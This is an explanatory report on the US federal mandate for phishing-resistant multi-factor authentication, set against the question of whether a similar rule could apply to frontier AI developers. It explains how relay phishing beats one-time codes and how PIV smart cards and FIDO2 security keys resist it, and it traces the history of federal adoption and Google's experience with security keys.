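# The United States federal mandate for phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, and whether it could apply to frontier AI developers

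## Passwords, login codes and how phishing defeats them

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two or more different kinds of proof to log in, such as a password and a code from a phone. It stops a thief who has only the password. Most common versions do not stop phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a counterfeit website and collects whatever they type there, including the password and code. In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, issued its *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (M-22-09). The strategy required agencies to replace the phishable versions with phishing-resistant MFA for their own staff and contractors by the end of September 2024.

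The order applies only to government agencies. Staff at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also log in to systems, and a thief who got far enough into those systems could copy a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and run it. Whether Washington could reasonably impose a similar order on these developers depends partly on how phishing works and partly on which parts of the government have the authority to do so.

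### Authentication factors

Security engineers sort proofs of identity into three types, called factors: "something you know", such as a password; "something you have", such as a phone or smart card; and "something you are", such as a fingerprint. The quoted terms come from *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022), published by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

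*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) defines MFA as a system that requires more than one distinct type of factor, so two passwords don't qualify. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the government's technical standards, publishes the guidelines. A single object can supply two factors. For example, a smart card that works only after its owner enters a PIN combines something she has, the card, with something she knows, the PIN.

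Multi-factor authentication mixes types of factor because they fail in different ways. An attacker can guess a password or watch someone type it, but has to steal or copy a device and build a replica of a fingerprint.

A password is the weakest of these on its own because it stays the same until someone changes it. If a site checks only the password, a thief with a copy can log in from any computer, and the site cannot tell the thief from the employee. Criminals get copies by breaking into an unrelated site where the employee used the same password, or by recording her keystrokes with malicious software.

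Many sites still check only the password. The security company Sophos (2026) found MFA lacking in 59% of the cases in its yearly report on attackers. Those cases include only organisations that had already been attacked, so the figure doesn't measure how common MFA is in general, but it does suggest how often an attacker with a stolen password faced no second check.

According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), exploited software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the 19 years of the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) gives the shares as 31% and 13%. Descope, which sells login software and so has an interest in the answer, attributes most of the drop in stolen credentials' share to a change in Verizon's method, and points out that attackers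 abused credentials at some stage in 39% of the breaches. The two figures for credentials are compatible because the 13% counts only how attackers first got in, while the 39% also counts what they did once inside.

Adding almost any second factor helps a good deal against password guessing and reuse. NIST tells sites to disable a login device after at most 100 failed attempts in a row, and 100 guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one. An attacker is therefore better off getting the employee to hand over the code.

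### How a look-alike site gets past the code

Suppose a federal employee checks her pay at payroll.agency.example, and an attacker registers payroll-agency.example, which differs by one character. Internet names are organized from right to left, so only whoever controls agency.example can create payroll.agency.example. The hyphenated version is a separate name that a stranger can buy.

The employee follows a link to the look-alike. It may have come in an email or turned up in a search; NIST counts it as phishing either way. Then:

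1. She types her username and password into the look-alike, which passes them to the real site.
2. The real site accepts the password and asks for a code. The look-alike displays the same request.
3. She reads six digits off the app on her phone, which shows a new code every 30 seconds, and types them in.
4. The look-alike passes the code on with most of the 30 seconds still to run.
5. The real site finds that the code is correct and opens a session. The session belongs to the attacker, whose connection delivered the code.

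This is a relay attack. The attacker does not need to break the code, and its short lifetime offers little protection because forwarding six digits takes only a moment. Real sites also have to accept a code for somewhat longer than it stays on the screen, to allow for clock drift, slow networks and slow typists.

The way the phone makes the code shows why the site can't detect the trick. The phone and the site share a secret key K, and each calculates

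code = truncate( f(K, T) )

where T is the current time, counted in 30-second steps, and f is a cipher or a hash function, a calculation that nobody can practically run backwards. The site compares its own result with the one it receives. The inputs are the key and the time. The address of the page on which the employee typed the code is not among them, so a code she types into payroll-agency.example is identical to one she types into payroll.agency.example.

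Sites also accept each code only once, which prevents a replay, where a thief records a code and tries it again later. This doesn't prevent a relay, because the employee never contacts the real site, so the attacker's use of the code is the first.

Codes sent by text message fail in the same way, because the real site texts the employee a code and she types it into the fake page. Attackers can also steal codes through SIM swapping, in which they persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card they control. CISA warns that they can also intercept messages by exploiting weaknesses in the signalling system between phone networks. The public phone network is now the only channel for login secrets that NIST classes as "restricted". An organisation that still relies on it must offer an alternative, tell users about the risk and plan for the possibility that NIST will stop accepting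 it.

Phishing can also defeat push approvals, where the phone shows a prompt and the user taps to accept. The employee types no code for the look-alike site to collect, but when that site relays her password, the real site sends a genuine prompt to her phone. She accepts it because she is in the middle of logging in and expects a prompt.

Push fatigue, which CISA's *Implementing Number Matching* also calls push bombing, requires a stolen password but no fake site. The attacker sends repeated prompts until the user approves one by accident or to make them stop. The usual remedy is number matching, in which the login page displays a number that the user must type into the phone, so a user who didn't start the login has no number to enter. This works against push fatigue, but a look-alike site can display the real page's number, and an employee who believes the site is real will type it into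 her phone. CISA therefore recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet move to phishing-resistant MFA.

These methods rely on manual entry, which, according to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, does not tie the proof to the session in which the site receives it. A person can therefore enter the proof on the wrong site. Training staff to check addresses more carefully helps somewhat, but the defence still depends entirely on an employee noticing a detail as small as a hyphen. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person trying to log in. OMB warned agencies in 2022 that software can run these attacks from start to finish, cheaply and in bulk.

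### Logging in without sending a secret

The alternative relies on a key pair, two mathematically related numbers that a device generates together. The device keeps the private key and gives the public key to the website. It can sign data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one or forge a signature without the private key.

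To log the employee in, the site sends a challenge, a random value that it has not used before. Her device returns

s = sign(private key, challenge)

and the site checks s against the challenge and the public key it has on file. The private key never leaves the device. An eavesdropper who records s gains nothing, because the next login brings a new challenge.

A break-in at the website also does less damage if the site stores public keys, because a thief can use them to check signatures but not to make them. With 30-second codes, the site has to store the same K as the phone, so a thief who copies the site's keys can produce everybody's codes.

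A challenge and signature alone do not stop the relay, however. The look-alike site could fetch a challenge from the real payroll site, pass it to the employee's device, and send the signature back. NIST therefore counts a cryptographic login as phishing-resistant only if something in the exchange binds the signature to the party the device is actually talking to. NIST recognises two ways to do this.

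One defense is to bind the login to the website's name, as FIDO2, the family of open standards behind security keys and passkeys, does. The employee's device stores its private key under the name payroll.agency.example. When her browser is on payroll-agency.example, the device has no key for that name, so it signs nothing and the attacker has nothing to forward. The login fails even if the fake site completely fools her, because software compares the two names character by character and finds a hyphen in one where the other has a dot.

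The other way binds the login to the connection. Personal Identity Verification (PIV) cards, the smart cards that federal staff carry, do this by signing data unique to one encrypted connection. In this case, that is the connection between the employee's computer and the look-alike site, so the signature does not match the attacker's own connection to the payroll site.

Both methods still use two factors. The employee typically unlocks the private key on her device with a PIN or a fingerprint. NIST requires the PIN to stay on the device, so it isn't sent to any website, real or fake.

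Phishing-resistant MFA stops relay attacks, a large class that is easy to mount, but NIST lists several limits to the protection it gives. Malicious software on an employee's laptop may be able to use a connected key without her consent. Once she has logged in, the site identifies her browser by a temporary session secret, and a thief who steals that secret doesn't need to log in. NIST regards the replacement of lost devices as the weak point of many systems, since a persuasive caller may get a help desk to issue a new credential. An employee who chooses to help the attacker can defeat practically any login method.

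### Who can order a change

The federal rules are based on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2014, which replaced a 2002 act with the same initials. The 2014 act requires agencies to secure their systems and report on them each year, and it divides the job of supervising the agencies.

OMB sets information security policy for federal agencies. The section of FISMA in govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* directs OMB's Director to oversee agencies' information security, require protections in proportion to the risk, and report to Congress every year on how well agencies are doing.

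CISA does much of the day-to-day work of administering OMB's policies, a task FISMA assigns to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who heads CISA's parent department. FISMA also lets the Secretary issue "binding operational directives" to agencies, though OMB's Director can revise or repeal any that depart from OMB policy. Outside the government, CISA mostly gives advice. It "strongly urges" all organisations to adopt phishing-resistant MFA, but does not require companies to do so.

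NIST writes the technical documents. The Commerce Secretary makes some of them compulsory for federal systems, under a statute in the legal archive OpenJurist, and an agency head may set stricter standards. Temoshok and colleagues state in their login guidelines that private organisations may use them voluntarily.

An OMB memorandum is an instruction to the heads of agencies. Its number gives the fiscal year and the order of issue, so M-22-09 is the ninth of fiscal 2022. Agencies have to follow these memoranda because Congress gave OMB authority over them in this field. The memoranda are not statutes, though, and OMB can change one by issuing another. For example, M-22-09 extended M-15-13, an earlier order to encrypt web traffic over the public internet, to connections inside agencies' own networks.

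These agencies are, broadly, the executive departments, other executive branch bodies and the independent regulators. OMB's authority under this section mostly excludes national security systems, such as those that handle intelligence or military command. For certain other defence and intelligence systems, the law gives OMB's main powers to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

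The rules do not apply directly to a private company, because it is not an agency, but they can apply to systems it runs for one. If a contractor runs payroll.agency.example for an agency, FISMA covers that system, and the agency must ensure that it meets federal requirements. FISMA does not cover the contractor's own email or the payrolls it runs for private customers. Likewise, FISMA covers a system that an AI company operates for an agency, but not the servers where the company keeps model weights for its own business.

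## Smart cards for federal staff, 2004 to 2020

When OMB issued M-22-09 in 2022, most federal employees and contractors already carried a card that could defeat a relay attack. Agencies had begun issuing these PIV cards in the mid-2000s, mainly to control who could enter federal buildings. Many agency computer systems still accepted a password instead.

### A badge that became a login

The federal smart card mandate began in August 2004, when President George W. Bush signed *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-12* (Bush, 2004). Agencies were issuing ID of very uneven quality, even for sites that terrorists might attack, so the directive ordered a single mandatory standard for federal employees and contractors. Issuers had to check each holder's identity properly and hold official accreditation. The ID had to resist forgery, and machines had to be able to verify it quickly.

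Under the directive, agencies had to require the new ID "to the maximum extent practicable" for access to buildings and information systems. The directive exempted national security systems, and it did not mention smart cards or phishing.

NIST published the standard, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 201, in February 2005. The Commerce Secretary can make standards of this kind compulsory. One part covers how agencies check people and issue cards, and the other covers the card itself. The card contains a chip that can calculate as well as store data, so it can hold a private key and sign with it, which later made the card useful against phishing.

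Bush gave agencies eight months from the standard's publication to start requiring the ID. *Implementation of Homeland Security Presidential Directive (HSPD) 12*, by OMB's Director (Bolten, 2005), spread the work over about three years. Agencies had to apply the new identity checks to new staff by October 2005 and start issuing cards by October 2006. They had until October 2007 to give cards to current staff, or October 2008 for employees with more than 15 years' service. Bolten also told them to require the card for access to computer systems, with priorities based on risk.

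### How a PIV login works

The security of the login depends partly on how the agency issues the card. NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* (2013), the version of the standard that applied until 2022, requires the employee to appear in person with two identity documents. The agency takes her fingerprints and photograph and confirms that a background investigation is at least under way. It normally waits for the results of automated record checks, but after five days it can issue the card based on the FBI's fingerprint check alone. No official can issue a card alone. Before handing over the card, the issuer compares the employee's fingerprints with those taken earlier.

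When an agency issues a card, the card's chip generates its own key pairs, according to *Personal ID Verification* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress. The private key used for logging in stays on the chip. A certification authority, which vouches for keys, then signs a small file called a certificate that contains the employee's identity and public key. Any website that trusts the authority can use the certificate to identify whose key it is, even if it has never dealt with the employee before.

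Suppose she now logs in to payroll.agency.example from her office laptop:

1. Her browser opens an encrypted connection using TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the browser and the site swap fresh random numbers and agree on encryption keys, and the site sends its own certificate.
2. The site asks for her certificate. She puts the card in the laptop's reader, and the browser sends the certificate stored on it.
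3. She types her PIN, which unlocks the private key. The card stops accepting PINs after too many wrong guesses, with the limit set by her agency.
4. The card signs a hash, or short digest, of the handshake messages so far.
5. The site checks the signature using the public key in her certificate and its own record of the handshake.
6. The site checks that the certificate is genuine, has not expired and has not been revoked.

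The software vendor LiveAction, in *About PIV/CAC Authentication*, calls this mutual authentication, since the user and the site prove their identities to each other in the same way. In symbols, the card returns

s = sign(private key, hash(transcript))

where the transcript is the record of the handshake. This is a signed challenge in which the whole record takes the place of a single random number.

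To check that a certificate is genuine, the site follows a chain of signatures. The certification authority signed the employee's certificate, and a higher authority signed the certification authority's own. The chain ends at a "root" certificate that the site's computers already hold (slides from the industry group Secure Technology Alliance, 2014). To check whether the certificate has been revoked, the site consults a published list or an online service. If the employee loses her card, the agency must revoke the card's certificates within 18 hours of her report, and sooner in urgent cases. Anyone who finds the card in the meantime still needs the PIN.

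The standard requires similar checks before the issuer replaces a lost card or resets a forgotten PIN. The issuer matches the employee's fingerprints or other biometrics against its records or the card. If no match is possible, an official inspects her documents and compares her face with the photograph on file. NIST allows PIN resets over the internet only if the card confirms the match, so persuading a help desk by phone shouldn't be enough to get one.

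### Why the relayed signature fails

Suppose the employee lands on the look-alike site, payroll-agency.example, and it asks for her card. She inserts it and enters the PIN. The card doesn't compare web addresses, so it signs for the fake site as it would for the real one.

Two connections are now open. Her browser and the look-alike share one handshake, with transcript A. The attacker's computer and the real payroll site share another, with transcript B. The attacker receives

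sign(private key, hash(A))

but the payroll site will accept only

sign(private key, hash(B))

The random numbers, the sites' certificates and the values used to agree on encryption keys all differ between the two handshakes, so the hashes differ too. The payroll site rejects the signature, and the attacker can't create a valid one without the card's private key.

The attacker could try to make the two transcripts identical by passing every message along unchanged, including the real site's certificate. The employee's browser would then expect a certificate for payroll-agency.example but receive one for payroll.agency.example, so it would show a warning. Even if she clicked past the warning, her browser and the real site would have agreed on encryption keys that the attacker didn't have, so he couldn't read or alter the traffic he was relaying.

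The protection disappears if the payroll site also accepts a username and password. The look-alike site can then collect the password and relay it, and the employee may never notice that she didn't need her card. A PIV card therefore prevents phishing only on systems that reject password logins, so the number of cards agencies have issued is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

### Cards issued but not used

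Agencies concentrated on issuing cards but still issued them late. GAO found in 2008 that none of the eight agencies it reviewed had met the October 2007 goal, as reported in Government Technology's *Feds Make Limited Progress with ID Cards*. Most weren't using the electronic functions of the few cards they had issued. GAO attributed this partly to OMB, which had stressed issuing cards over using them.

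In February 2011, OMB shifted its emphasis from issuing cards to using them. By then, 4.5 million of the 5.7 million federal employees and contractors had cards, or 79%. OMB Director Lew's memorandum M-11-11, *Continued Implementation of Homeland Security Presidential Directive (HSPD) 12*, required each agency to issue a policy by the end of March that made the card the common means of access to its buildings, networks and systems. An attached plan from the Department of Homeland Security required every new system to accept PIV cards before it went into operation. From October 2011, agencies also had to upgrade existing access controls before they could spend technology refresh money on anything else.

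The memorandum brought no new money. SecureIDNews' *White House demands agencies actually use PIV cards* (2011) described vendors cheering and agencies complaining of "another unfunded mandate". Until then, many agencies had used the card as little more than a badge to show a guard.

GAO reviewed the same eight agencies again that year. Five had bought equipment that let substantial numbers of staff log in with the card, but none of the five required the card as the main way to log in.

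NASA had fitted card readers to 83% of its Windows desktops and set up its network and 622 applications to accept the card, but NASA officials estimated that only 10% of users logged in with it. Staff could log in with a password instead. They told NASA in a survey that they saw little benefit in the card because they still needed a password for other applications and for logging in from other devices.

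The Interior Department had a similar gap. It had ordered the use of smart cards for all remote access by December 2010, but of the roughly 17,000 people who regularly connected from outside its offices, between 8,000 and 9,000 had laptops set up for the card, and about 3,000 used it regularly.

These are officials' estimates from a few agencies, so they can't give a government-wide rate. They show that installing the technology was not enough to change how people logged in. A NASA employee who used the card every morning still had a working password that a look-alike site could steal.

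### The 2015 breach and the Cybersecurity Sprint

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal personnel policy, disclosed that intruders had stolen personnel records and background investigation files. OPM set the rules on who could hold a PIV card and handled the background investigations for cardholders, so the breach exposed some of the records on which the card system relied.

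After the second major breach at OPM, the federal chief information officer, Tony Scott, ordered a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint", as Federal News Network's *Analysis of Preliminary Results of 30-day cyber sprint* (2015) recounts. Agencies had to fix critical software flaws, identify their most valuable data and systems, and reduce the number of administrators with wide powers over a system. They also had to move quickly to stronger logins, starting with those administrators. On 9 July Scott told reporters that some agencies had already reached 100%, according to FCW's *A successful cyber sprint, with a questionable finish line* (2015).

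Scott published the results in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century*. During the sprint, strong authentication at civilian agencies had risen from 42% to 72% of users. Privileged users, whose accounts could do the most damage, had started lower, at 33%, and reached nearly 75%.

The 72% covers the large civilian agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act. The act applies to 24 departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, which Scott left out because its size could distort the total. The starting figure of 42% came from the agencies' previous quarterly reports, so some of the rise may have happened before the sprint began.

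Strong authentication meant a PIV card "or an alternative form", which Scott did not define. The figure may therefore include people who logged in with codes that a look-alike site could relay. It is also a share of users, so it doesn't show how many applications accepted only the card.

Even so, a rise of that size suggests that much of the earlier delay came from low priority rather than missing technology. In 2011, GAO had already listed weak management commitment among the main obstacles. Many staff already had cards, and a month of White House pressure got agencies to use them far more. The sprint also led to a longer-term cybersecurity plan for civilian agencies, which OMB issued later that year.

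### Why coverage stayed partial

A month of pressure could not remove some obstacles. One was that many people who worked for the government had no card. Bolten's rules let each agency decide whether to give cards to volunteers, seasonal workers and guest researchers staying less than six months. Contractors came and went too quickly for some agencies to keep up. The Interior Department counted 400 to 500 remote locations that needed a mobile station to issue cards. In March 2011 the eight agencies that GAO audited had given cards to 91% of employees, 69% of contractors and 35% of other personnel.

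Having some staff without cards weakened security for those who had them. GAO found that agencies couldn't require the card partly because they had no procedure for staff who lacked one. If a system has to admit a seasonal firefighter with no card, the easiest solution is to keep the password option for everyone. Giving such staff a different strong login would avoid this, but it takes planning and money.

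The cards were also hard to use with phones and tablets, which generally have no smart card slot. NIST designed the card for readers attached to desktops and laptops, and published FIPS 201 two years before the first iPhone came out. By 2013 the standard allowed agencies to issue derived PIV credentials, which let someone with a valid card get a new key stored on the phone itself, but agencies then had to issue and manage a second credential for each person.

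Old applications caused trouble on the server side because a program written to compare a typed password with a stored one can't read a certificate. Agencies had to rewrite these programs or put other software in front of them. Lew allowed exceptions only in extenuating circumstances, such as when an agency was about to shut a system down. The rule was demanding for agencies with hundreds of ageing programs and no extra budget.

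Partly for this reason, agencies could ask for the card when an employee logged in to the network but keep passwords for the applications behind it. Someone counted as a PIV user could still type several passwords a day. This arrangement protects against an outsider trying to log in to the network, but an intruder who gets in another way, such as through malicious software on a laptop, faces only passwords. It also works poorly for cloud applications, which staff may be able to reach without going through the agency's network. After the sprint, Federal News Network published a call for "every application on every system" to move from passwords to two-factor login.

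OMB took up these problems in May 2019 with M-19-17, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (Vought, 2019), which replaced M-11-11. OMB told agencies to rely less on the boundary between the inside and outside of a network and to base access decisions on each user's identity. It kept PIV as the primary login for federal employees and contractors, and told agencies to use derived credentials and make their applications and devices accept them.

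Vought also told agencies to test authenticators other than the card that met the intent of HSPD-12. The results would inform NIST's guidelines and government-wide rules, including those for mobile devices and cloud services. He told the Commerce Department to write guidance on new kinds of derived credential, which would let agencies use other devices while still relying on the identity checks behind the PIV card. But M-19-17 set no deadline for agencies to stop accepting passwords.

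## Security keys and passkeys, 2014 to 2021

While federal agencies were trying to get staff to use their smart cards, Google was developing a login device for people without an employer to issue them a card. The device keeps a private key inside its own hardware, as a PIV card does, but needs no reader or certification authority. It became the basis of the second phishing-resistant method that M-22-09 accepts.

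### From Google's offices to a web standard

A security key is a small device, usually a USB stick with a button or touch sensor. Lang, Czeskis and their colleagues at Google, who designed it, assumed that most users would fall for a good look-alike site and type in their passwords, so the protection could not depend on users spotting the fake (*Security Keys*, 2016). They ruled out one-time codes because attackers could relay them. Smart cards resisted phishing but needed readers and driver software, and browsers made users choose a certificate from a list, where a wrong choice could reveal their identity to an unrelated site. Slides from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that adopted the design, describe it as "Smartcard re-designed for modern consumer web".

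The alliance published the design as an open standard called Universal Second Factor (U2F). Google offered it to the public in October 2014, and Dropbox and GitHub followed in 2015. For years U2F worked smoothly only in Google's Chrome browser. According to ImperialViolet's blog post *Security Keys* (2018), websites had to reach the keys through a hidden Chrome extension or Firefox add-ons.

W3C, the consortium that sets standards for the web, replaced this arrangement with Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, which lets every website request a key-pair login in the same way from any browser that supports it. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* dates the first version to March 2019 and the second to April 2021, nine months before M-22-09.

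FIDO2 consists of WebAuthn and a companion protocol that the browser uses to communicate with the device. U2F only added a security key alongside a password, but a FIDO2 device can also check a PIN or fingerprint itself, so it can supply both factors and the site can stop using passwords.

### Registering a key

Suppose the federal employee from the earlier examples registers a security key with payroll.agency.example. She first has to log in some other way, so that the site knows whose account the key belongs to. Then:

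1. The site sends her browser a random challenge, along with its site identifier, which here is payroll.agency.example. The challenge in W3C's sample code is 32 bytes long.
2. The browser checks that the identifier fits the address of the page she is on. It then writes a short record called the client data, which contains the type of request, the challenge and the page's true address.
3. The browser sends the site identifier and a hash of the client data to the security key.
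4. She touches the key and enters her PIN. The key generates a new key pair for this site alone.
5. The key returns the public key and a credential ID, a label for the new key pair. The site stores both with her account.

Each website got a different key pair, so two sites that compared records could not tell from the public keys that they had the same visitor.

A cheap security key with little memory can serve any number of sites. In the design by Lang and colleagues, the device encrypts each private key with a secret that only it holds, and the website stores the encrypted key as the credential ID.

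### Logging in, and what the device signs

When the employee returns, the site sends a new challenge and the credential IDs it has on file for her. Her browser writes new client data, again including the page's address. She touches the key and enters her PIN, and the key looks up the private key for that site.

The device then assembles a short block called the authenticator data. As Ubisecure's *FIDO WebAuthn API* sets out, the block contains a hash of the site identifier, a set of flags and a signature counter. One flag records that a person was present, and another that the device checked who it was, for example by PIN. The hash function is SHA-256, which turns any input into a 32-byte digest. In symbols,

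authenticator data = SHA-256(site identifier) ‖ flags ‖ counter

where ‖ means "followed by". The device signs this block together with the hash of the browser's record:

s = sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

*AuthenticatorAssertionResponse*, a reference page for web developers, gives the same two ingredients. The site receives s, the authenticator data and the client data itself. It checks that:

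- the client data contains the challenge it just sent and its own address
- the authenticator data contains the hash of its own identifier
- the flags show that the employee was present and, if the site requires it, that the device verified her
- the signature matches the public key on file.

The site's address therefore affects the signature twice, through the identifier and through the client data. The six-digit code did not depend on the site's address.

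The counter rises with every signature, so if a site receives a lower value than before, someone may have cloned the device.

### The look-alike site tries again

Now the employee follows a link to payroll-agency.example and enters her username. The attacker's computer starts a login at the real payroll site with that username and receives a genuine challenge and her credential ID. The attacker needs her device to sign the challenge.

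The look-alike page can first request a signature from her browser under the identifier payroll.agency.example. The browser rejects the request before it reaches the device, because a page can use only its own domain or a parent of that domain as the identifier, and payroll.agency.example is neither.

Next, the page can request a login under its own name, payroll-agency.example, which the browser permits. The device has no key for that name. Sending the real credential ID doesn't help, because the device refuses to use a credential under any name other than the one it was created for. In the U2F design, the device returns the same error as for an unknown ID, so the attacker can't tell that the credential is hers.

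The attacker might then persuade the employee to register her key with the look-alike site. The device would create a new key pair and sign the challenge with it, but the real site would reject the signature because it has no copy of the new public key. The signed data would also contain the look-alike's address. If the attacker changed the address in the client data, the hash of that data would change and the signature would no longer match.

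All of this depends on a browser that has not been compromised. Malicious software that controls the employee's laptop could misreport the page's address. Requiring a touch for every signature limits what such software can do while she is away, but a basic security key has no screen, so she can't see what she is approving. Lang and colleagues concede that a clever attacker could change the amount of a payment while she approves it.

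As with PIV, security keys and passkeys no longer protect against phishing if the site also offers a phishable login method, such as a text code for anyone who clicks "I don't have my key".

### How FIDO2 compares with PIV

The two methods use similar cryptography but divide the work differently between the agency, the website and the user.

| | PIV | FIDO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the user's identity | The agency checks her documents, fingerprints and background, and a certification authority signs a certificate with her identity | No outside party; each site links a public key to an account it already has |
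| Hardware | Smart card and card reader | Security key that connects by USB or wirelessly, or a chip built into a laptop or phone |
| Revocation | The agency revokes the certificate, and every system that checks for revocation refuses it | Each site where she registered must remove the public key from her account |
| Phone support | Most phones have no card slot, so she needs a separate derived credential | The phone can hold the private key itself or connect to a security key wirelessly |
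| Cost | Card, readers, issuing offices and a certificate system | Nothing extra for built-in hardware; from about $6 to $20 for a basic security key in 2016–2018 |

Lang and colleagues found keys for as little as $6, and the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) gave the retail price of a basic key from the manufacturer Yubico as $20. Neither price includes the work of changing applications to accept the keys or helping staff who lose them.

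The most important difference is who vouches for the user. A FIDO2 login shows that the person holds a previously registered device, but not who registered it. This hardly matters for a shopping site, but a payroll office needs to know that the account belongs to a particular employee. An agency using FIDO2 has to establish the employee's identity before she registers, and it has to protect registration itself. If a password alone is enough to register a new key, a thief with the password can register his own and then log in with a phishing-resistant method.

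An employer can avoid this by setting up the key itself. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), an early draft of the standard's fourth version, describes an employer that mails a security key with the credential already on it and sends a temporary PIN by another route. The procedure resembles issuing a PIV card but does not involve a certificate.

Revoking a lost key takes less work than the table might suggest if the agency uses single sign-on, where staff log in to one central service that then admits them to the agency's applications. Removing the key from that service stops it from being used to log in to any of those applications, though existing sessions may continue for a while.

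### Passkeys on one device or several

A passkey is a FIDO2 credential that can be device-bound or synced. The private key of a device-bound passkey stays in the hardware that created it, such as a security key or a laptop's security chip. An employee who loses the device loses the passkey, so she needs a backup passkey or a recovery procedure.

The private key of a synced passkey is copied between the user's devices, usually through an account with Apple, Google or a password manager. A user who replaces her phone can recover the passkey by signing in to that account on the new one.

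The 2019 version of WebAuthn did not provide for copying credentials between devices. It defined a credential as bound to a single authenticator, W3C's term for the device or software that holds the private key, and only that authenticator could use it to sign. The 2026 draft covers both synced and device-bound passkeys, using synced ones in its consumer example and device-bound ones in its workforce example.

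Device-bound and synced passkeys both defeat look-alike sites because their signatures depend on the site's address. To use a device-bound passkey, an attacker needs the device and the employee's PIN or fingerprint. With a synced passkey, he can also try to take over the account that syncs it, perhaps by posing to the provider as an owner who has lost her phone. An employee could also sync a work passkey to a home computer that her agency doesn't manage. For these reasons, an agency may reasonably trust a synced passkey less than a device-bound one, even though neither is easy to phish. NIST later wrote specific rules for synced passkeys.

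### Attestation

An agency that wants only device-bound passkeys needs to know what kind of device holds each private key. It can't tell from the public key, which looks the same whether the private key is in a tamper-resistant chip or in a file. Attestation provides this information. When an employee registers a passkey, the device signs the new public key with a second private key that the manufacturer built in, and sends a certificate for that second key. The site can then check the device's manufacturer and model, and refuse models that don't meet its standard.

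If every device had its own attestation key, websites could use the keys to track people from site to site. Lang and colleagues therefore recommended that a whole batch of devices share one key. A site can then learn which batch a device belongs to but can't identify the individual device. But if a batch has a flaw, a site that blocks it locks out everyone with a device from that batch.

They considered two alternatives. A trusted third party could vouch for each device anonymously, but it would always have to be online and would learn the identities of many users. More advanced cryptography would remove the need for a third party, but one such method had taken about 16.5 seconds in an earlier test on cheap smart card hardware, and the goal for registration was roughly one second.

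Attestation is optional, and a site receives none unless it asks. Some devices offer only "self attestation", in which the new private key signs its own attestation. This signature shows that the device holds the key but not who made the device. An agency issuing its own PIV cards rarely faces this problem, because it chose the cards.

### Google's experience with its own staff

Before the mandate, much of the public evidence on how security keys perform in practice came from Google, which helped design them and promoted their use.

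Google first used security keys internally. By 2016 it had given them to more than 50,000 employees, on average about two each, to replace devices that produced one-time codes. Lang and colleagues compared the two methods over two days and found that staff logged in faster with security keys. About 3% of logins with codes failed, while none failed with security keys. Staff also needed less help with the keys, and Google's support organisation estimated that the change saved thousands of hours a year.

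These results suggest that the keys were practical, at least at Google, a technology company whose staff mostly worked on computers it managed. They don't show how well the keys stopped attacks. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that protection against phishing was hard to quantify because it shows up only in "what did not happen".

In July 2018, Google told KrebsOnSecurity that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. A spokesperson said there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" in that time.

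A figure of zero across so many people is impressive, since Google's staff are attractive targets. But Google didn't say how many accounts it had lost to phishing before 2017 or how many attempts it faced afterwards, so we can't calculate how much the keys helped. The count also leaves out any takeover that nobody noticed. The vast majority of staff had already switched to security keys by the end of 2015, so comparing the periods before and after 2017 wouldn't show the keys' full effect. The requirement probably mainly removed the weaker option for the remaining staff.

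The case is better evidence that a very large organisation can require the keys and keep working. Agencies had struggled for years to enforce such a requirement. At NASA, for example, card readers went unused.

### The 2019 study of login challenges

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods against real attacks. The researchers, from Google and New York University, studied cases where someone tried to log in to a Google account with a stolen password, and Google found the attempt suspicious and asked for further proof.

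They went back over logins from late February to the end of May 2018 and assembled three groups of attacks:

- 300,000 login attempts by automated bots
- 50,867 challenges that Google had put to phishers, drawn from a sample of 400,000 accounts whose passwords the phishers had stolen
- 453 challenges to attackers who had singled out particular people, across 214 accounts.

Each method's prevention rate is one minus the share of challenges that the attacker passed. The margins below are for 95% confidence.

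| Further proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code from an app | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Too few cases |

The samples for text codes and prompts are large, except for targeted attacks. Any of these methods stops an attacker who has only a list of passwords. Text codes do noticeably worse against attackers who have chosen a specific victim, and about one in four of those attacks succeeded. Prompts did better than text codes by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that this is because a prompt shows the device and location of the login, which may alert the victim.

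Even so, the 96% prevention rate probably overstates how well text codes resist a relay. It counts an attacker as stopped if he gave up or asked for a different challenge, and phishers skipped 38% of the text-code challenges. Many of them may have had no relay set up. As relay tools become cheaper, fewer attackers will have a reason to give up, and the rate should fall.

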